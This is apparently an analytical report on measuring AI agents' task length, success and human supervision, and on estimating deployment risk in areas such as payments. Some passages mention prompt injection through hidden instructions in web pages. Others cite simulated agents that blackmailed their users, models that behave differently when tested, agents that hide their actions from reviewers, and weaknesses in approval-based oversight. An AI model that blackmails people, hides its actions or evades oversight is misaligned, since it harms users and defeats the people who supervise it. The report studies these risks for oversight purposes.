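A task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. A rise in the time horizon from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Likewise, if the typical Codex request grew from three minutes of human work to 30, the new requests might be barely harder for the agent.

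Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's software tasks are contrived and that its sample of people is small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges much of the first criticism, noting that its tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. METR (2026) adds that most months-long human projects require collaboration, and none of its tasks do. These objections limit what a horizon can show about jobs in general, but they matter less when comparing models on the same tasks.

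### Three kinds of hours

Anthropic's February study put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours beside the length of the longest Claude Code turns, then about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap of more than four hours doesn't measure how much of the model's ability people leave unused.

| Measure | Whose time | On which tasks |
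|---|---|---|
| Human-time estimate | A person's, as estimated by a model | Requests that people actually made |
| Running time | The agent's | Requests that people actually made |
| Time horizon | A person's, mostly measured | Test tasks that the model completes half the time |

Suppose an agent works seven times as fast as a person. It would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, so a user who let it run for 42 minutes could be delegating work close to the model's five-hour time horizon. Subtracting 42 minutes from five hours would give more than four unused hours, when the real gap was almost zero. If the agent instead spent 42 minutes on a job that a person could do in ten, the real gap would be four hours and 50 minutes, about half an hour more than the subtraction gives. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they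 complete, but the ratio varies by model and task, so no single factor converts an agent's running time into human working time.

Even the two measures of human time define the human differently. METR's hours are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, whereas the Codex instructions refer only to "an experienced human". A programmer who knows the code might fix a fault in 20 minutes that would take a new contractor two hours. Subtracting a Codex estimate from a METR horizon would therefore mix two kinds of human time. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate, and for the same model it is much shorter at 80% than at 50%.

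To test whether people underuse a model's ability, researchers would need human-time estimates and success rates for the same real tasks. If agents succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks people gave them, people could probably delegate longer ones. If agents failed half the time on those tasks, they would have little unused ability for that kind of work.

### Attempted and completed tasks

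The length of a requested task doesn't show how much the agent completed, since it may fail after two minutes on a task that would take a person eight hours. Anthropic's June study measured success in Claude Code in two ways. For judged success, a model used the transcript to classify whether the person had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. Verified success also required at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

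| User's expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial judged success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The gap between the columns is too wide to give a single success rate. The verified rate is probably too low, because many successful sessions leave no firm evidence. A memo has no tests to pass, for example, and a satisfied user may close the window without comment. The partial rate counts unfinished work as a success and relies entirely on a model's reading of the transcript. Users' habits also affect the results. Managers had the highest verified success rate in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

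Neither measure covers what happened after the session. Code can pass its tests and still fail when customers use it, and Anthropic couldn't determine whether people kept the code. With the project owners' permission, a provider could check whether the code from a sample of sessions was still in the projects a month later.

Success rates are more useful when researchers separate them by the length of the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, does this for the company's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

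| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both estimates are rough because two points always fit this curve perfectly and both horizons depend on the curve's shape at or beyond the edges of the data. But they are far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The companies, tasks and methods all differ, so this comparison can't show how much harder real work is. OpenAI has made a more direct comparison and, according to Newsroom America, found that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite.

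Success also varied between tasks within OpenAI. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The average success rate would therefore rise if researchers delegated more monitoring, even if the agents hadn't improved.

In a September post under the same title, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that it said could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can be true even though agents completed only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, because a system that can do some tasks that take days may still fail at most shorter ones.

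When people delegate longer tasks, the work agents complete can also grow more slowly than the work delegated. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete 46% of them without help, which amounts to 138 hours of human work. If the researchers switch to 100 six-hour tasks and the agents complete 35%, the total is 210 hours. The work delegated has doubled, but the work completed has risen by only about half. People may still be able to use parts of the unfinished tasks, but someone has to check which parts are sound.

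### What a tool list can reveal

Public tool lists contain almost no information about how complex the delegated tasks are. An agent can use the same browser tool to check a shop's opening hours or to compare 40 suppliers and fill in an order form for the best one. Both tasks might appear in a catalogue as `browser_click`. A longer list doesn't necessarily mean harder tasks either, since a server with one tool that runs any command can support more complex work than a server with 30 calendar tools.

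Narrow tools provide slightly more evidence of task complexity. A tool that can only return an account balance can't complete a complicated task by itself, but an agent can call it as one small step in preparing a company's accounts. If developers published more tools for saving an agent's memory, scheduling its work or starting other agents, a catalogue might also show growing interest in long tasks. This evidence would be weak, because developers can add such features to a product whose users never need them.

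Published skills are a better public source. A researcher could give a model the instructions for each skill and ask how long a person would need to follow them, as Johnston and colleagues did with requests. The estimates would describe the work that skill writers had in mind, and would still need to be weighted by use. A skill with 20 steps may have no users, or its users may need only the first step.

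In Anthropic's work on its API, a model rated the complexity of the goal behind each tool call after reading the preceding conversation and the agent's standing instructions. The model needed this context because the tool alone may not reveal how complex the goal is. The goals ranged from editing a line of code to writing a compiler, and an agent could use the same file-editing tool for both. Regulators who need to know how complex the tasks are will therefore have to ask the companies that hold the conversations.

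### Measures to report together

A provider could describe the complexity of its agents' work fairly well with four measures for each month:

- requests per user, for everyone and for a fixed group of users;
- human time per request, including the median, the 90th percentile and the shares above one and eight hours, with first turns shown separately;
- judged and verified success in each band of human time;
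- running time in each band, with the model version.

Suppose a provider published these figures for two months:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per user | 10 | 60 |
| Requests that would take a person eight hours or more | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Users with at least one such request | 5% | 26% |
| Verified success on those requests | 10% | 20% |
| Median running time on those requests | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |

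Together, the figures show that people sent six times as many requests of about the same difficulty, and that agents completed the long ones faster and more often. Someone who saw only the third row would think that people had begun to delegate much harder work, while the last row alone might make the work seem easier. Price, actions per prompt, parallel agents and skills would add detail but wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

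Comparing companies requires one more step, because each provider estimates human time with its own model and instructions. SWE-chat, a public dataset of real coding-agent sessions that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic cite, could serve as a common reference. If each provider ran its classifier on the same sessions and published the estimates, outsiders could see whether one company estimates eight hours for a task that another estimates at four. Paying programmers to do a few dozen of those tasks without AI would then show which company's estimates were closer to the time people need.

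## Measuring how far people supervise agents

An agent can send the same email with the same tool under very different supervision. Suppose the consultant's assistant addresses one email in 100 to the wrong client. If it sends emails without asking, all of those emails go out. If the consultant must approve each email and spots 80% of the mistakes, one email in 500 goes to the wrong client. If she approves out of habit and spots only 10%, one in 111 does, which is hardly better than no approval.

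Usage logs seldom show how carefully anyone looked, so researchers mostly rely on indirect measures.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval settings | Whether the agent must ask before it acts | Whether the user reads the request |
| Interruptions | How often a person stops the agent during a turn | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| The agent's questions | How often the agent stops to consult the user | Whether it asked at the right moment |
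| Human presence | Whether a person seems to be involved in a tool call | Reviews that take place elsewhere |
| Decisions | Whether the user or the agent made each choice | How much each choice mattered |

Step limits, which Pan and colleagues' survey recorded, also restrict an agent, but they don't require anyone to watch it.

Some researchers prefer a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator, where the agent has the least autonomy, to observer, where it has the most. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues piloted a similar scale in a survey of developers. Participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with five points between close supervision and independent work.

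### Approvals and interruptions

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

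Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate alone doesn't measure how well people monitor the agent. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 100 of 1,000 turns. Attentive users might interrupt 60 of those turns and 30 others. Inattentive users might interrupt nine turns with mistakes and 81 without. Both groups interrupt 9% of turns, but the first catches 60% of the mistakes and the second catches 9%.

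Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% when users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

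People who approve actions one at a time can stop the agent by refusing a request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse 3% of permission requests. If each turn contains three requests, and each request has an independent 3% chance of refusal, users will refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³). Experienced users interrupt the agent about as often. Researchers would need to count refusals and interruptions together to learn whether people stop agents more often as they gain experience.

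### Other explanations for the trends

Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns may also contain more actions. In Anthropic's later study, a prompt led to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If new and experienced users' turns contained these same numbers of actions, interruptions would have fallen with experience from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rose per turn.

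The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic published its results five months after the earliest of them could have signed up, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Suppose a quarter of new users give automatic approval in 40% of their sessions and the rest do so in 13%, for an average of about 20%. If only the first group keeps using the product long enough to reach 750 sessions, the rate among experienced users will be 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits.

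Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers suggests that the autonomy developers give agents depends more on the developer than on the activity. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and developers' preferences for particular activities.

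Default settings complicate the trend in approvals too. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, so some of the rise may reflect people learning how to change that setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Researchers who continue the old series should therefore separate sessions in which a person approves actions, those in which software checks them, and those with no check. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the product for a sudden growth in trust.

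The old manual setting was often less strict than it sounds. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, so a session can appear to need manual approval when the agent can do almost anything without it.

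Fatigue may also weaken supervision. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after at least 50 requests.

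The fall is consistent with fatigue, but it could also occur because people who reach 50 requests click faster from the beginning. Unless Anthropic randomised when the dangerous command appeared, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic published the result to support its new default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

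Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers compensate for giving agents more autonomy. Higher autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons between activities and types of action, but with greater use of safeguards in none of 110 comparisons. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give reason to doubt that experienced users who approve actions automatically always monitor the agent in some other way.

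Better data could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Comparison to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | New and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity | Interruption rates are the same |
| Default settings | People who joined just before and just after the default changed | Approval habits differ from the first session |
| Self-selection | The first 50 sessions of people who became heavy users and people who stopped | Future heavy users already gave automatic approval more often |
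| Fatigue | Harmless test requests at random points in a session | Users catch fewer as requests accumulate |
| Active monitoring | Turns with and without a known mistake | Experienced users interrupt mainly after mistakes |

The final comparison matters most for safety because it measures whether people catch mistakes. A provider could select sessions in which a test failed or the agent deleted the wrong file, then check whether and how quickly the user stepped in.

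### When the agent asks

An agent can also involve a person by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation before acting, so a high question rate doesn't mean that the agent usually checks before doing something risky.

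*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in its public dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The difference from Anthropic's result may be partly due to how clarification was defined. The paper gives calls to a dedicated question tool as an example of clarification. If only those calls were counted, the figure would leave out questions that the agent asked in ordinary text at the end of a turn.

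The users also differ. SWE-chat covers open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording software. If a user abandons everything the agent produced, the session usually doesn't enter the dataset, so the measured interruption rate may be too low.

Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections, rejections and reports of failure that users sent after a turn finished. These followed about 46% of prompts, far more than the share of turns that users interrupted. Such feedback is useful when someone can still fix the code, but it comes too late to stop an email or a payment. It is also a poor measure of how well people review the work. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote some of the code as in sessions where it wrote nearly all of it, yet code from the latter introduced about three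 times as many security flaws per line.

A better measure would compare when the agent asks with when people want it to ask. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A provider could find these moments in its logs and report how often the agent asked.

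### Human presence in a tool call

Anthropic can't measure interruptions of agents that other companies build on its models because it can't link their requests into sessions. Instead, it had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each of 998,481 tool calls. Claude found some human involvement in 73% of all calls, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

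These percentages are upper bounds because Claude sometimes found that a person was involved when no one was. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved. But it could, for example, mistake a customer for someone directing the agent when an automated system was only moderating the customer's message. Suppose Claude never missed a person who was involved, but wrongly found one in 20% of the calls that had none. Rogan and Gladen's correction for labelling errors would then put the true shares at 84% for simple tasks and 59% for complex ones, which is a wider gap than before the correction. The gap could be narrower if Claude makes this mistake more often on simple tasks. But even if Claude never made it on complex tasks, it would have to make it in about 61% of the simple-task calls that had no person involved to remove the gap.

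The upper bound applies only to involvement that Claude could infer from the conversation. A bank might have staff review every payment after the agent proposes it, and Anthropic would not see that step. Involvement also does not always mean supervision, since a person may write the first instruction and then leave.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures human presence by time instead. It classes supervision as low when a person is active for at most 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because a person who is active for one minute is present for half of a two-minute turn but only about 1% of a 90-minute one. Counting the decisions or risky actions that a person reviewed would make long and short turns easier to compare.

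### Who makes the decisions

To measure control, Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

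Other data support this division of labour. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In SWE-chat, the command Claude Code uses to present a finished plan makes up 0.1% of tool calls, but it is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Some interruptions may therefore be people rejecting a plan the agent asked them to review, which takes much less vigilance than noticing a mistake while the agent works.

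Control over planning doesn't prevent mistakes in execution. The consultant may decide which meeting to move, when to move it and whom to tell, while the assistant chooses only the email address. By a simple count, she made three of the four decisions, but the assistant's choice could still send confidential information to a stranger. This measure would be most useful to a regulator if it separately reported who made the decisions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

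### The deployment overhang

In its February study, Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is that the longest Claude Code turns grew steadily between model releases, whereas better models alone might have produced jumps. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also points to METR's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 could complete much longer tasks than its running times in Claude Code might suggest.

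The steady growth suggests that something besides new models affected how long agents ran, but the cause could have been changes in the product or its users. In the staff data, fewer mistakes by newer models could explain both the rise in success and the fall in interventions, even if people had always given models as much freedom as the models could handle. Some sessions may also have succeeded because of the 3.3 interventions that remained.

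The comparison with METR's tests is weaker still. Anthropic warns against directly comparing a person's working time with an agent's running time, yet concludes that the two measures together suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle. METR's horizon also allows the model to fail half the time, and few people would let an agent that unreliable use their accounts unsupervised.

Some limits on autonomy may have little to do with the model's ability. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, and more than half of the responses were about making agents' actions bounded, observable or reversible. A developer might therefore restrict even a very capable agent because its mistakes would be hard to see or undo.

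A provider could test for an overhang by randomly assigning similar tasks to the same model with frequent or infrequent check-ins, then comparing success and harm. If fewer check-ins made no difference, the model could handle more autonomy on those tasks. The result could differ between kinds of work, so finding no difference for software tests would not justify removing approvals for payments.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

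Outsiders who can't get a provider's logs can sometimes inspect the agent's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* demonstrates this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

| Attribute | What to look for | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
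|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Permission to run code | Conversation only | Any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | An isolated container | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Limits on rounds or automatic replies | Fixed sequence | No limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | The `human_input_mode` setting | Always asks | Never asks | 0.65 |
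| Observability | Logs and displays | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight received it for actions. Most developers kept the framework's default settings, so a regulator might influence many agents by persuading a few framework developers to choose safer defaults.

The method is inexpensive and carries little risk because nobody has to run the agent. But the raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine several frameworks. The human-input setting can also be misleading, since an application may have one agent that always consults the user and several that work without asking. Raters also can't tell from the code whether the user reads the requests. If the consultant's assistant always asks and she always clicks "yes", it would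 still receive the lowest autonomy score for human involvement.

### Agents that run unattended

Anthropic's June study left out unattended runs, including those by agents in automated pipelines, where nobody may be available to approve or interrupt their actions. Scheduled agents are also spreading to office work. Collab365 reports that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for such work, gained scheduled tasks and remote execution in 2026, but this doesn't show how many people use those features.

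Even when a person starts the work, the agent may do a lot between instructions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) studied sampled GitHub Copilot traces from June 2026, which contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls per session. It describes users making infrequent requests, with the agent working through a long autonomous loop after each one.

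The timing of AI use is indirect evidence of whether agents run unattended. An agent that ran continuously would do one-seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' token use in Ramp's data fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% of card transactions that take place on Sundays. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

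The data are good evidence against the idea that most business use runs around the clock, but they don't rule out a large unattended share. Suppose only 3% of supervised use falls on Sundays, because office staff take the day off more consistently than shoppers do. If unattended use is spread evenly across the week, it could make up 29% of the total and the overall Sunday share would still be 6.3%. Many unattended agents also respond to customer messages or code changes, which are more common on weekdays. Someone who starts an agent on Monday morning may also not check its work until Tuesday.

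Public coding projects show a much smaller weekend drop. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks pull requests, or proposed code changes, that carry signs of a coding agent. Between May and August 2026, agents opened 10.7% fewer pull requests on an average weekend day than on an average weekday. A later version of the page, with data to late October, puts the drop at 2.1%. A weekend day therefore had about 13% of the week's pull requests in the first version and 14% in the later one. But hobbyists often work on public projects at weekends, so this near-even pattern could come from people using agents on those days rather than from agents running unattended.

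People may review a background agent's work only after the run. In data from Cursor's *Insights Lab* on cloud agents that people started in June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of those with 12 or more turns. The merge rate was 67% for pull requests from the shortest conversations and 59% for those from the longest. The higher pull request rate in longer conversations doesn't prove that more human input improved the results, because people may continue only the conversations that are going well. A merge shows that a person or an automated system accepted the code, but not that anyone read it.

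Providers could measure unattended use more directly by recording whether a person, a schedule or another program started each run. They could then report how many actions with outside effects the agent took before anyone reviewed its work, and how much time passed before that review. If the consultant scheduled her assistant to reorganise her calendar every night, the record might show that it changed six meetings and sent four emails before she checked its work at 8 a.m. She could still undo the meeting changes, but her clients would have received the emails hours earlier.

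## Judging deployment risk from the indicators

The four emails that the consultant's assistant sent overnight may do no harm, or one of them may have given a client's confidential figures to a competitor. The expected harm depends on how many emails the assistant sends, how often one is wrong, how often someone catches the mistake in time, and how much harm an uncaught mistake does. The same four quantities matter for all the agents in an economy, but current indicators measure only the first at all well. Stein acknowledges that the study of published tools does not measure risks directly.

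### From indicators to expected harm

For one kind of action, such as sending emails:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × H

N is the number of actions, p is the chance that an action goes wrong through error or attack, c is the chance that a person or a technical safeguard stops it in time, and H is the average harm when nothing stops it. The total is the sum over every kind of action.

Suppose a company's agents edit files and make payments.

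| | File edits | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month (N) | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an action is wrong (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of stopping a wrong action (c) | 95% | 50% |
| Average loss from an uncaught mistake (H) | £1 | £2,000 |
| Expected loss a month | £5,000 | £50,000 |

Payments make up 0.1% of the actions but 91% of the expected loss. If the error rate for payments were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss from payments would equal that from all other actions. A regulator can't tell from any public indicator which error rate is closer to the truth.

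| Term | What the indicators offer | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| N, exposure | Tool calls in providers' records, with downloads as a rough substitute | Private tools and most providers' traffic |
| p, likelihood | Very little | Error rates in live use, and how often attacks succeed |
| c, supervision | Approval settings, interruptions and signs of a human presence | The share of real mistakes that people catch |
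| H, severity | Stakes scores and reversibility | Amounts of money, numbers of people affected and actual losses |

A rise in an indicator is therefore a reason to suspect more risk only if the other terms haven't fallen. If downloads of payment tools doubled while a better model halved the error rate, the expected loss would stay the same.

### Misuse, mistakes, misaligned action and correlated failure

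The terms differ depending on what causes the harm. In misuse, an attacker either uses their own agent or hijacks someone else's, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. According to Stein, criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hijacking works only if the agent reads text from strangers and has a tool that can do damage, so a list of an agent's tools helps to identify who is exposed. But past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones, because attackers will try harder as agents control more money. User supervision also doesn't prevent harm when the user is the attacker.

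Ordinary mistakes are easier to estimate, since a provider could have people check a random sample of finished tasks. Stein cites cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The success rates that providers already publish can't replace such checks, because most failures are harmless and some tasks counted as successes cause harm. For example, the consultant can move a meeting herself if the assistant fails to, but an email it sends to the wrong client is logged as a successful tool call.

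Misaligned action occurs when an agent pursues something that neither its user nor its developer intended. In simulations that Stein cites, misaligned agents have blackmailed their users. The underlying model determines how inclined an agent is to act this way, and the agent's tools determine how much harm it can do. Tests may underestimate p here. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. Estimates of c may also be too high, because an agent that conceals what it did could get past a reviewer who catches most honest mistakes.

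The formula handles correlated failure worst, because expected harm is an average. Suppose a million agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any day. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about 100 a day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose the agents all run on one model, and a flaw in it makes them all fail together on one day in 10,000. The average is still 100 mistakes a day, but they all happen on single days that come about 27 years apart on average, with a million mistakes each time. Banks can absorb 100 mistaken payments every day much more easily than a million in one day.

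Breeden warns that trading agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. The Bank is running experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden reports that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and Stein describes structural risks of this kind as mostly theoretical. The most relevant existing indicator is the finding by Staufer and colleagues that nearly all of 30 leading agents depend on three model families, which means a shared flaw could spread widely. To estimate the damage, a regulator would need to know how many consequential actions each model version carries out, which this indicator doesn't measure.

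### Scoring tool calls for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study comes closest to measuring severity and supervision in the same data. Claude scored each of the study's 998,481 API tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. If an action went wrong, a risk score of 1 meant no consequences and a score of 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The risk score therefore describes the severity of a failure (H) more than its probability (p). Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster.

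| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys, disguised as an ordinary feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
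| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most clusters had low risk scores, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. However, Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements, because it gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level. A score of 6 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 3, so the scores can't serve as values of H in the formula.

Averaging also hides rare, high-risk actions. If a cluster contains 99 trades with a risk of 1 and one trade with a risk of 10, its average is 1.09. Cryptocurrency trading may have scored lower than fixing bugs because most of the trades were small, or because they were simulated and Claude could detect this.

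The same uncertainty affects the top of the list. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations testing whether a model would carry out an attack. If so, the riskiest clusters are weak evidence of what customers do with agents. The scoring doesn't separate tests from real use, so nobody can calculate how much of the high-risk activity was testing.

Anthropic also reports that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Under Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, 21.5% of the tools they studied are irreversible. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that irreversible tools make up a much larger share of catalogues than irreversible actions do of actual use.

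### From a share to a count

Even a small share of irreversible actions can mean many of them. The 0.8% in Anthropic's sample was about 8,000 calls. If agents made 100 million calls a day, the same share would be 800,000 irreversible actions a day. The 100 million is an assumption, but a plausible one, since Atlassian alone reports more than five million calls to its server every working day. If one in 1,000 of those irreversible actions were wrong, agents would make 800 irreversible mistakes a day before any safeguard took effect.

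The two published percentages are compatible with any number of those 800,000 irreversible actions lacking a safeguard. The number is zero if developers always add safeguards to irreversible actions. It is 800,000 if they never do, which is possible because 20 million calls have no safeguard. Multiplying 800,000 by the 20% of calls without a safeguard gives 160,000, but this assumes that safeguards are equally common for all kinds of action. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the share of irreversible calls that had a safeguard.

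Labelling errors matter more than usual when the share is this small. Suppose Claude recognises 90% of irreversible actions but wrongly flags one in 200 reversible actions. The labelling-error correction used earlier for tools then gives a true share of about 0.34%, or 335,000 actions a day. If Claude instead flags no reversible actions but misses half of the irreversible ones, the true share is 1.6%, or 1.6 million a day.

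The number of calls an agent makes doesn't measure the size of their effects, because a single call can email one customer or 10,000.

### The payments monitor

The Bank of England began working with the AI Security Institute in 2025 to understand the risks that advanced AI agents could pose to financial stability. As part of this work, Stein used the census of published tools to track servers that can handle payments. A model rated each server on a five-point scale based on its description.

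| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing designed for payments | DesktopCommanderMCP, which controls a computer |
| 1 | Show information about payments | asher-mcp, which reads bank accounts |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, without paying | A tool that sends a client an invoice link |
| 3 | Pay through another company | A tool that pays through Stripe or PayPal |
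| 4 | Pay directly | base-mcp, which sends cryptocurrency |

This scale mostly measures the action space, although Stein calls it a scale of payment autonomy. Whether the user must approve each transfer depends on the application that connects to the server, so a level 4 server may be used with more human oversight than a level 3 server. The scale also doesn't measure the size of payments, so a tool that can pay £1 million through PayPal ranks below one that can send only £5 in cryptocurrency.

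Level 0 is the most misleading category because it probably includes general-purpose browser servers, which aren't built for payments but let an agent buy things online if it has the user's card details. General-purpose tools account for about half of downloads, so the monitor could miss what may become the most common way for agents to pay.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but it is unclear how many of them can move money. Stein writes in the main text that they have "payment execution capabilities", which would mean levels 3 and 4. The chart caption, however, refers to servers with any payment tools, which could include those that only display a balance. Stein's blog post for the AI Security Institute gives a rise from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026. Both series double about every 2.6 months, so the growth rate is less uncertain than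 what the servers can do.

Labelling errors could also make the level too high, because payment servers are only 8% of the dataset. Six people checked the labels and agreed with the model 83% of the time. If the model correctly identified every payment server but mislabelled one in 25 of the other servers as payment servers, nearly half of the 1,578 servers counted as payment servers would not be.

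### How much of the growth is specific to payments

The number of payment tools rose 34-fold in 13 months, but the number of all published tools rose 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools appear to have grown no faster than the rest. A financial regulator who saw only the first figure would be alarmed.

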